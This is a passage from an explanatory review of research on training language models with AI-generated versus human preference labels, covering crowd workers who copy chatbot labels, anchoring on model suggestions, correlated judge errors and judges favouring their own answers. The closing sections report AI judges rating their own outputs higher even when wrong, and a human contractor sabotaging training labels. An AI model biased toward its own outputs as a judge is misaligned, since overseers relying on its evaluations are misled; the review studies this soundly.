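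The two kinds of labels may have led to different mistakes. The summariser trained on human labels sometimes invented a plausible detail, such as the writer's age, when the one trained on model labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote run-on sentences. People ranked 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which summariser wrote which, and their rankings showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

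A tie can also mean that the experiment could not detect a difference. On a fourth dataset, which the researchers left out of their main results, neither kind of label meaningfully improved the starting model once they corrected for length, so that tie doesn't show which labels are better. On the three main tasks, both kinds of label clearly improved the model, which makes those ties much more informative.

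### When the judge is stronger than the demonstrations

A strong model can teach a weaker one by labelling its answers or by writing answers for it to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that researchers had often credited the labels with gains that came from using a stronger teacher. Many open models were trained on demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels by GPT-4, so the second step introduced a better model as well as a new kind of training.

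To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the demonstrations, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and trained several open models in different ways. GPT-4's labels improved most models that had been trained to imitate GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, without any preference labels, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4.

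A toy problem suggests why imitating a stronger teacher's answers can improve a student model more than training on a judge's labels of its own answers. The problem has 100 possible answers ordered by quality, with the teacher's clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A judge labels 500,000 pairs of the student's answers by their true quality, and the student trains on those labels. It improves, but it rarely produces anything as good as the teacher's typical answer, so the judge has few excellent answers to reward. A student that instead imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers ends up better on average.

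In the main experiments, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. This normally favours training on labels, which makes the result more surprising, but it also means that no person confirmed the finding. Sharma and colleagues did not train any models on human preference labels, so their results don't show whether human labels would have worked better than GPT-4's. They warn against assuming that imitation would also be enough when people supply the data, because people often write worse answers than the ones they would choose.

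The objection therefore doesn't undermine the tie in Lee and colleagues' study, because the versions trained on AI and human labels began from the same starting model. It might explain part of their gains over that model, which had learned to summarize from Reddit users' hurried summaries. But the gains did not require a stronger judge. When the smallest PaLM 2 labeled the data for a model of its own size, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the 71% achieved with the largest judge. For helpfulness, the starting model itself scored answers during reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

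A developer who already has access to a strong model can use its labels or its answers as cheap alternatives to human preference labels. The answers may even be cheaper to produce than the labels, because a model acting as a judge has to process two answers to compare them.

### Labels from a very small model

A judge that has learned the task from human labels may not need to be large. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) split Anthropic's conversation data into two parts. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on the human labels in the first part, then had it label the second. They then trained larger models on the second part, using either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

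The small model's labels matched human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, yet they appeared to work slightly better for training. A separate reward model gave an average score of 4.84 to a student trained on the small model's labels and 4.63 to one trained on human labels. The pattern was the same for larger students, for three other model families and for Reddit summaries. A student trained on labels from GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 4.52. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, training on the small model's labels and training on human labels came out about equal.

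The results are weaker evidence about the labels than they seem. The student scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning, so every labeller's labels produced a large gain, and the differences between labellers were small by comparison. Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the small model had chosen the opposite answer from the human annotator, and its score still rose to 4.01. Part of the training was imitating the chosen answers, and either answer in a pair may be much better than what an untrained model would write. If so, the experiment could not easily distinguish good labels from bad ones.

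Tao and Li suggest that the human labels were often wrong. When the small model and the annotator disagreed, the evaluator scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time, but it scored the annotator's choice at least as high in the other 55.7%.

The evaluator may also be wrong. *DualEval* (2026), a study of methods for testing language models, checked two other reward models on pairs of answers where people had picked a clear winner. The better model chose the same answer as people 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the subject, and the weaker one 57% to 71%. A 0.2-point gap in a reward model's scores is weak evidence that one set of labels is better unless human raters confirm it.

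The small model also needed human labels to learn from, so the method reduces the need for human labels but doesn't remove it. With human labels on only a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,000 pairs, the two kinds of training still produced almost the same scores, 4.31 and 4.37.

Simple rules can also help make up for a shortage of human labels, though to a lesser extent. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) labelled extra pairs of answers with rules such as preferring the longer answer or the one with fewer offensive words. No rule matched people's choices in Anthropic's data more than 60% of the time. The extra labels improved reward models when there were few human labels, and helped less as the number of human labels grew.

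### Choosing which pairs people should label

Adding model labels to human labels does not always help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, and raters did not prefer the resulting summaries to those produced using human labels alone. However, the AI labeller and the human annotators had labelled the same pairs, so people spent most of their effort on pairs the AI could handle. Later methods try to send people only the pairs where human labels will make a difference.

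*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) uses the content of each pair of responses to decide whether a person or a model should label it. The researchers collected both human and model labels for thousands of pairs, trained reward models on many different mixtures, and scored each one on a standard test. They used the results to predict a reward model's score from the kinds of pairs that people had labelled. For a new dataset, the method considers many ways of dividing the pairs between people and a model, then picks the one with the highest predicted score. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

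Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead look for signs that the judge has already made a mistake. In their method, *RLTHF*, GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores both responses in each pair. Suppose GPT-4o preferred letter A to letter B, but the reward model gives A 0.5 and B 2. The chosen letter scores 1.5 lower, so this label conflicts with the pattern in the others. The method ranks all the pairs by this gap.

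The method keeps the labels at the top of the ranking because they are usually right. It reverses those at the very bottom without human review because the conflict there is so strong. People label the doubtful pairs just above the bottom group. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the model labels that look most reliable. That reward model then produces a new ranking, and people label another batch.

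The researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset. In total, the method used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's conversations (roughly 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the Reddit summaries (roughly 6,500 pairs). Repeating the process without human labels hardly helped. On the conversations, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people labelled the doubtful pairs.

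Xu and colleagues then trained assistants on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred these assistants' answers to the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
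| Human labels for all pairs, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF matched full human labelling and may have beaten it, but with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, a two-point difference could be chance. Claude judged the assistants' answers, with no human judges. The researchers chose Claude because a GPT model might favour assistants trained on GPT-4o's labels.

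The "human" labels are a bigger problem. The researchers collected no new ones for the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the existing human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's ratings, which was 25% of those for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. RLTHF's "human" labels all came from this corrected set. Real annotators would have made more mistakes, especially on the doubtful pairs that the method selects. The correction also required a full set of human labels, which a developer trying to save 94% of the labelling work would not have. The result shows that a few very good labels on the right pairs can be enough, but not that ordinary annotators would supply them.

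Models trained on the original human labels did only slightly better than models trained on GPT-4o's labels, by 1.8 points on conversations and 0.2 on summaries. That is close to the tie Lee and colleagues found with human raters and an older judge.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use human labels mainly to guide the judge models. They train a reward model on model labels and test it on pairs that people have labelled. For each test pair, they retrieve similar unlabelled pairs, taking more when the reward model did badly. They retrieve eight if it gave the response people preferred a probability of 0.5 or less, and three if it gave 0.7. Several judge models label the new pairs, with the most similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continues without people and ends with 26 million pairs.

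One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, predicted human choices 70.6% of the time on a test of real preferences. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 67.7%, and earlier open reward models scored 59% to 64%. The researchers' own comparisons indicate that the human labels and the guidance they gave the judges both contributed. But the human labels were not independent of AI, because annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

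Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for pairs where a small model's label is probably wrong, using three larger models as a check. Suppose the small model gives answer A a 0.8 chance of being preferred, while the larger models give it 0.3 on average. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

0.3 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46.

If the larger models also gave 0.8, it would be 0.16. The method collects correct labels where the error is largest, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

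A recent test of how to choose pairs used synthetic users and preferences, with no real annotators. It measured how well the trained model predicted each user's preferences. Correct labels for 20% of the pairs closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training entirely on model labels and training entirely on correct ones. For example, if those two extremes scored 60 and 70, a model trained on the mixture would score about 68.

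### Tasks and languages without a good comparison

Among these training studies, only Lee and colleagues had people judge the finished models. Lee and colleagues, Tao and Li, and Xu and colleagues all used the same two sources of data, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations, so their studies support one another less than they would if each had used different data. Both sources are in English and date from 2022 or earlier, when the models writing the answers were much weaker than today's. A review from April 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, still relied on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback.

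Their results are good evidence about short summaries and ordinary conversations, but they do not cover long reports, large programs or work that takes an AI agent many hours, where a judge may miss important errors. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

For languages other than English, most of the evidence is about how often model judges agree with people. *IndoPref* (2025), for instance, tested 12 models as judges against 4,099 human comparisons of answers in Indonesian. But in English, agreement with people was a poor guide to how well a model trained on the judge's labels performed, and it may be no better in Indonesian.

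In some expert fields, reward models may not learn much even from human labels. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The best one predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a reward model trained on AI labels did equally well on such a task, that might only mean that neither kind of label was very useful.

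## Annotators who use language models to do their work

Every comparison between human and model labels depends on people having produced the human ones. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, annotators have been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply. If most annotators do this, a developer who pays for human labels is mostly buying model labels, at a hundred times the price of getting them directly from a model.

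Some annotators use models although their employer forbids it, while others, like the annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, have permission. Some employers supply a model's suggested label themselves and ask the annotator to confirm or correct it. Only forbidden use is cheating, but any of these arrangements can produce labels that aren't independent human judgments. In many of the studies below, workers received no instructions about AI, so the figures measure how often people use models, not how often they break rules.

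### Estimates from a writing task

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and much-cited estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written for an older study from summaries ChatGPT wrote for the same task, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It marked 21 (46%) as generated with a 50% probability cut-off, and 15 (33%) with a 98% cut-off. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

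The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which let them partly check the classifier. It marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it marked 10 as generated.

About a month later, the three researchers and several colleagues gave a similar task to 161 people on Prolific, a website where academics recruit paid participants. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimates that 33% to 35% of the summaries were model-generated. The range comes from three counting methods, two of which adjusted for the classifier's errors.

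The agreement between the two studies is reassuring about the method but is weak evidence about other tasks. The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so it is close to a worst case for annotators relying on models. Comparing two short answers, by contrast, takes seconds, and pasting them into a chatbot may take longer than reading them.

### Estimates from ordinary online studies

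In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week, which is better evidence than a classifier's guess about where a text came from. They matched these histories by time with the workers' Prolific records and had a model decide whether ChatGPT's output had answered, or materially contributed to, any part of each submission. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 (1.0%) of the 712,930 submissions the workers made between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not measurably rise over that period.

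Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so one use in three years was enough to count. Only 13.5% of them had help on 2% or more of their submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Two-thirds of a dataset's annotators can therefore have used AI even when 99% of the answers are the workers' own.

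Asking workers about their AI use gives a lower figure. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to reveal their own AI use. Comparing the average count with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%. But 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had ever used it on a study, the total would be at least 43%. Some of the gap may be because the workers with histories had completed more studies, but some is probably due to forgetting or concealment.

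The 1% figure could be too low or too high. The histories covered only ChatGPT, but three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. People who share their chat histories may also be more honest than average. On the other hand, weekly users presumably rely on ChatGPT more than other workers do, which would push the figure up.

Workers' use of AI seems to depend heavily on the platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. This included 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. Some of the MTurk accounts may belong to the same few operators, because 41% of them came from closely related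 internet addresses. An average of the two rates would understate the problem for a developer who hires from MTurk without checks and overstate it for one who hires on Prolific.

### Ratings and multiple-choice answers

Some people use language models for ratings and comparisons as well as writing, and this use matters most for AI training. Among the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% included help with something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation. But assisted submissions were so rare that those with help on a choice, rating or exact answer made up only about 0.5% of all submissions.

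Xu and Malkin could not observe how people answered multiple-choice questions, but they found that participants flagged for AI use got a simple reading question right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Current chatbots all answered that question correctly, so the flagged participants had probably pasted generated text into the boxes that required writing and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much thought. If so, the bad ratings came from inattentive people, and a developer looking for signs of AI would miss the cause.

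None of these studies covers contractors who compare answers for an AI company all day. Their work is more repetitive than a survey and often pays better, and their employer may watch them more closely. These differences could raise or lower the rate at which they use language models.

### Reports from companies that train models

The evidence on that kind of contractor comes from journalists. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, written for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox spoke to three people who worked on such projects, some of which involve rating ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another, who did not enjoy the job, admitted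 to using AI and said "I just needed a little boost". This contractor supplied what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Two of the three worked through Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

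A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described giving bad labels without using AI, which a ban on AI would not have prevented. To sabotage the training, the contractor either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If a careful annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time, random choices would be right 50% of the time, and a saboteur who always reverses a careful judgement would be right 25% of the time. One such saboteur would therefore do as much damage as two people who choose at random, although the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters.

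Similar complaints go back to the first year of ChatGPT. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes internal documents that *Inc.* obtained from Scale AI, which had also supplied annotators for InstructGPT. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded a programme meant to have experts train Google's models with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were removed came back by disguising their location. A Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had removed spam before anything reached customers. If that is right, the documents are not evidence that Google trained on the spam.

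Accounts like these show that the practice exists in commercial work and that employers take it seriously, but they can't show how common it is. One of OpenAI's internal documents mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. A hundred dismissals among ten thousand people would be 1%, but that could happen whether 1% of them used AI or 40% did and most weren't caught. The contractors Cox interviewed also belonged to chat channels where people post suspicious examples and ask whether they are AI-generated, which would make the practice look common almost regardless of its actual rate.

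*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed what they took to be AI use. This doesn't show what share of workers used AI, because a researcher could say yes after noticing one such worker in a study of hundreds. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

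### Catching and preventing it

Reviewers who check contractors' work for OpenAI are instructed not to use AI detectors, which the document quoted by Cox describes as unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a contractor which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide. At Scale AI in 2023 and 2024, by contrast, supervisors were encouraged to run submissions through the detector ZeroGPT.

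Some evidence supports the newer instructions. When Veselovsky and colleagues ran a commercial detector on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, it flagged only six. Their own classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time in tests, but they had built it for a single task, using known examples of human and model writing. Few employers could build one for every new project.

Speed is a poor indicator of whether an annotator used a language model. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 28 counted unusually fast work as a sign. In the Prolific summarising experiments, people who admitted using a model finished about a fifth sooner. But flagged participants in the drone survey typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Odd questions may work better. When Xu and Malkin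 asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

A rating contains no prose to inspect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose checking whether annotators agree with one another more than a model's labels can explain. The developer has a model label every pair of answers, then looks only at the pairs where the model chose, say, answer A. Suppose two honest annotators each chose A on 70% of those pairs. If their choices had nothing else in common, they would match on

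0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the pairs. If they actually match on 75%, the extra 17 points come from something that both people noticed and the model did not. Two annotators who copied the model would match on every pair. But they would also match if the developer compared one person's label for one pair with the other's label for a different pair, so their extra agreement is zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method by adding simulated cheaters to real datasets. It was more robust to different mixtures of honest and dishonest workers than the alternatives they tried. The method works best when the developer's model is the one the annotators copied. It may miss people who form their own opinion and then blend it with a model's, and it rates each annotator as a whole without showing which labels they copied.

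Preventive measures can reduce crowd workers' use of language models, but they don't eliminate it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a second experiment on Prolific that divided 720 people among nine versions of the summarising task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of summaries were generated by a language model. The figure fell to 15.9% when people were asked directly not to use one and were shown the text as an image, which they couldn't copy. Disabling copy and paste also reduced use, but asking people to write "in your own words" had almost no effect.

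These measures have drawbacks. People told not to use a model wrote slightly worse summaries, judging by how many of the abstract's keywords they kept. Disabling paste also removes one of the best clues to who is using a model. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" or "traffic jam" to open questions, and at least 27% still seemed to have used AI. A few had apparently switched off the code that blocked pasting.

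Asking for answers written without AI may have more effect on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three AI agents that can operate a web browser to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version, but none of 30 at the version that included the request. Perplexity's agent completed 21 attempts at the ordinary version and 7 at the other. Agents have become far more capable since then, and someone determined to cheat could write a more persuasive prompt than "Fill out the survey for me".

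Workers have little financial incentive to stay honest. Prolific workers were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, nearly the same rate as for their other submissions. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm 60 cases in which the study had banned AI and a payment decision had followed, and the worker was paid in all of them. They recommend tracking each worker's record across many studies. Removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%, if a platform could identify them in advance.

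### Labels suggested before the person decides

Some employers have a judge model label each item first and an annotator review the result. This keeps a person responsible for every label, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how GPT-4's suggestions affect the labels of 410 annotators from Prolific. Most read excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about Covid-19 vaccines and marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, appeared in each. A control group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes listed under the excerpt, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or the suggestions already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts in every condition, and a theme counted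 if at least three of them chose it.

The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how these were displayed. Telling people that the list came from AI did not prevent the effect. All five annotators chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, but 38% when the themes were already highlighted.

Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse than the control group on test questions with fairly clear answers.

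The change was large enough to alter a conclusion. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 mentions. With GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second place. GPT-4 also seemed much better at the task, although its own labels were the same, when the correct answers came from people who had seen its suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing themes and wrongly added ones, it scored 0.79 against those answers and 0.47 against the control group's.

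Nobody knows which set of labels was better, because the themes are matters of interpretation and people working alone often disagreed. GPT-4's suggestions may have included things the annotators had missed. The annotators were crowd workers with no stake in the subject, and experts might resist the suggestions more. A label that a person revised after a good suggestion could well be better for training, but it is useless for testing GPT-4 because GPT-4 influenced it.

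Annotators don't always accept a model's suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos left only 24% of the model's suggested segments unchanged. They moved boundaries and renamed or split segments but deleted none, so they may still have been working within the model's structure. An annotator comparing two answers, however, can only accept or reject the model's suggestion.

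A little extra work also discourages people from correcting labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked suggested labels for tables of emissions data. They let more errors through when they had to supply the right label for each one they marked wrong. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer of the model's mistakes.

The remedy is to have annotators decide before they see the model's label. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe et al., 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this when labelling sentences by who might say them, such as a parent or a vegetarian. One annotator per language judged each sentence before considering any model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the model disagreed, along with some chosen at random, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The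 model was still useful because its disagreements helped show which labels were most likely to be wrong.

This order keeps only the first label independent of the model. If experts review mainly the disagreements and sometimes choose the model's label, the final labels will match the model's more closely than the first ones did. A developer who wants to know how often people agree with a model judge therefore has to save the first labels and measure agreement on those. The same caution applies to a model's written critiques, which can help raters find errors but also influence their decisions.

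### What copied labels do to measured agreement

Suppose people who work independently agree with a judge model on 70% of pairs. The developer doesn't know that annotators copied 30% of their labels from that same judge. The copied labels always agree with it, and the remaining 70% of labels agree with it 70% of the time, so the measured agreement is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79.

If a judge model agrees with annotators' own labels 70% of the time, and 30% of the labels are copied from that judge, measured agreement rises to 79%. In general, if a is the true agreement and c is the share of copied labels, the measured figure is c + (1 − c)a. With 1% of labels copied, the rate of assistance in the Prolific histories, it would be 70.3%, a negligible difference. With 84% copied, matching the share of MTurk participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged, it would be 95%. Copying from a different model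 inflates the figure less. If that model agrees with the judge 80% of the time, copying 30% of the labels from it raises measured agreement only to 73%.

The formula also gives a rough measure of anchoring in the vaccine experiment. Agreement with GPT-4's themes rose from 40% to at least 81%, as it would have if the majority had copied two-thirds of them.

Checking how often annotators agree with each other, a common safeguard, would barely detect the copying. Suppose two people working independently also agree 70% of the time, and each copies 30% of labels at random. Both copy on 9% of pairs and always match there. On the other 91%, they match 70% of the time, so their overall agreement is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.70, or about 73%. The developer would see that the judge agrees with people 79% of the time, more often than people agree with each other, and might conclude that the judge is better than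 an extra annotator. Without copying, both rates would be 70%. Copying can't explain the similar pattern that Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2, because people had labelled that data before ChatGPT existed. But it is a good reason for caution about newer comparisons that don't describe how they kept annotators from using models.

### Whether it follows that annotators are unnecessary

Annotators' use of models gives developers some reason to remove the annotators. Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone who ends up with a model's answers could have prompted the model directly, and probably more cheaply. The developer could also have got better labels by choosing a strong judge model, showing it each pair in both orders and recording its probabilities. When an annotator secretly copies a label, the developer doesn't know which model or prompt produced it. The copied work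 may even be good. In the Prolific experiments, generated summaries kept 40% of the abstract's keywords, compared with 31% for summaries that people wrote.

But the premise is much too weak to support the argument. Across the ordinary studies on Prolific, people did nearly all the work themselves. The very high figure for MTurk comes from a single short survey, and it is at least as good a reason to hire elsewhere as to stop hiring. Annotators who use a model can also still exercise judgement, for example by asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term and then rejecting its opinion.

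Even if every annotator copied labels from a language model, that would show only that copying was the easiest method for people paid by the task, not that the labels were right. The contractor who picked the worst answers on purpose also found an easy way to finish, and that isn't evidence that the choice between answers didn't matter. The case for replacing annotators in routine comparisons rests on experiments in which models trained on human labels and models trained on model labels performed about equally well, so it doesn't depend on whether annotators use ChatGPT.

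Copying has the opposite implication for evaluation, because each copied label makes the test easier for the judge to pass. If copying increased, developers would need to supervise annotators more closely, pay them better or hire different ones. OpenAI's contractors seem to assume this, since they pay reviewers to look for AI use and forbid the reviewers to use AI themselves. An independent human label therefore costs more than Lambert's $1 to $10 suggests, because the price must also cover making sure the annotator didn't copy it from a model. This gives developers a reason to save such labels for jobs where independence matters.

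## What happens when models learn from the judgements of models

When one model's judgements train another, people may not read the answers at any stage. The obvious worry is that this process is circular and only reinforces the models' existing mistakes. That worry covers several problems with different causes and remedies. Some of these problems also arise when people supply the labels.

### Random errors and systematic errors

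Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy and model labels are biased. These two kinds of error affect training very differently. Suppose 30% of a developer's labels are wrong at random. For every 70 labels that push the model the right way, 30 push it the opposite way, leaving a net push of 40. The model still learns the right lesson, but more slowly. If the wrong 30% all result from a judge model's preference for headings, the model being trained also learns to write headings.

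In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) had models answer mathematics problems, marked each answer against the known solution, and calculated how training on those marks would change the model's parameters. They then changed some of the marks and repeated the calculation on the same answers. Flipping up to 30% of the marks at random left the direction of the change intact, but the direction was lost when they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right.

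Scattered labelling errors matter less as a dataset grows because they mostly cancel out. If 100 examples each push the model one unit in the same direction, the total is 100 units. If 100 errors each push it one unit in unrelated directions, the total is about 10, the square root of 100. With 10,000 of each, the totals are 10,000 and about 100, so the errors shrink from a tenth of the signal to a hundredth. Errors that follow a rule grow as fast as the signal, so adding more labels doesn't remove them. Human labels lose their advantage here if annotators all copy from the same chatbot, because they then repeat its consistent mistakes.

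### Errors that different models share

One way to deal with a biased judge is to add other judges and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the three judges make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, so the developer gains no accuracy by paying for the other two. If they make identical errors on half the pairs and independent errors on the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

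Different models' errors are partly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published results of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of results, covering 349 models and mostly questions with ten options, they had picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These gaps are large, although some of the agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to err together.

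Using judge models from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. But more accurate models, though they made fewer errors, shared a larger proportion of them, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

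Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In training, a judge like this would reward a student model for the mistakes they share. The researchers recommend using known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and model.

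### Self-preference

A judge and a writer share the most errors when they are the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who wrote what. If two models measured the same quality, the average scores they gave their own summaries against each other's would add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, the total would be 1.3. The total was above 1 for every pair of models in the study, which means that each model scored its own summaries higher than the other model in the pair did.

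The researchers suspected that models favour their own summaries because they can recognise them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary the prompt said was theirs, even when the label was false. These results suggest that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers point out that a correlation can't prove it. The results for Llama 2 are especially weak, because it reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order of the summaries changed.

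The experiment also does not show how much of the preference was undeserved, since a strong model's summaries may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The stronger judges chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

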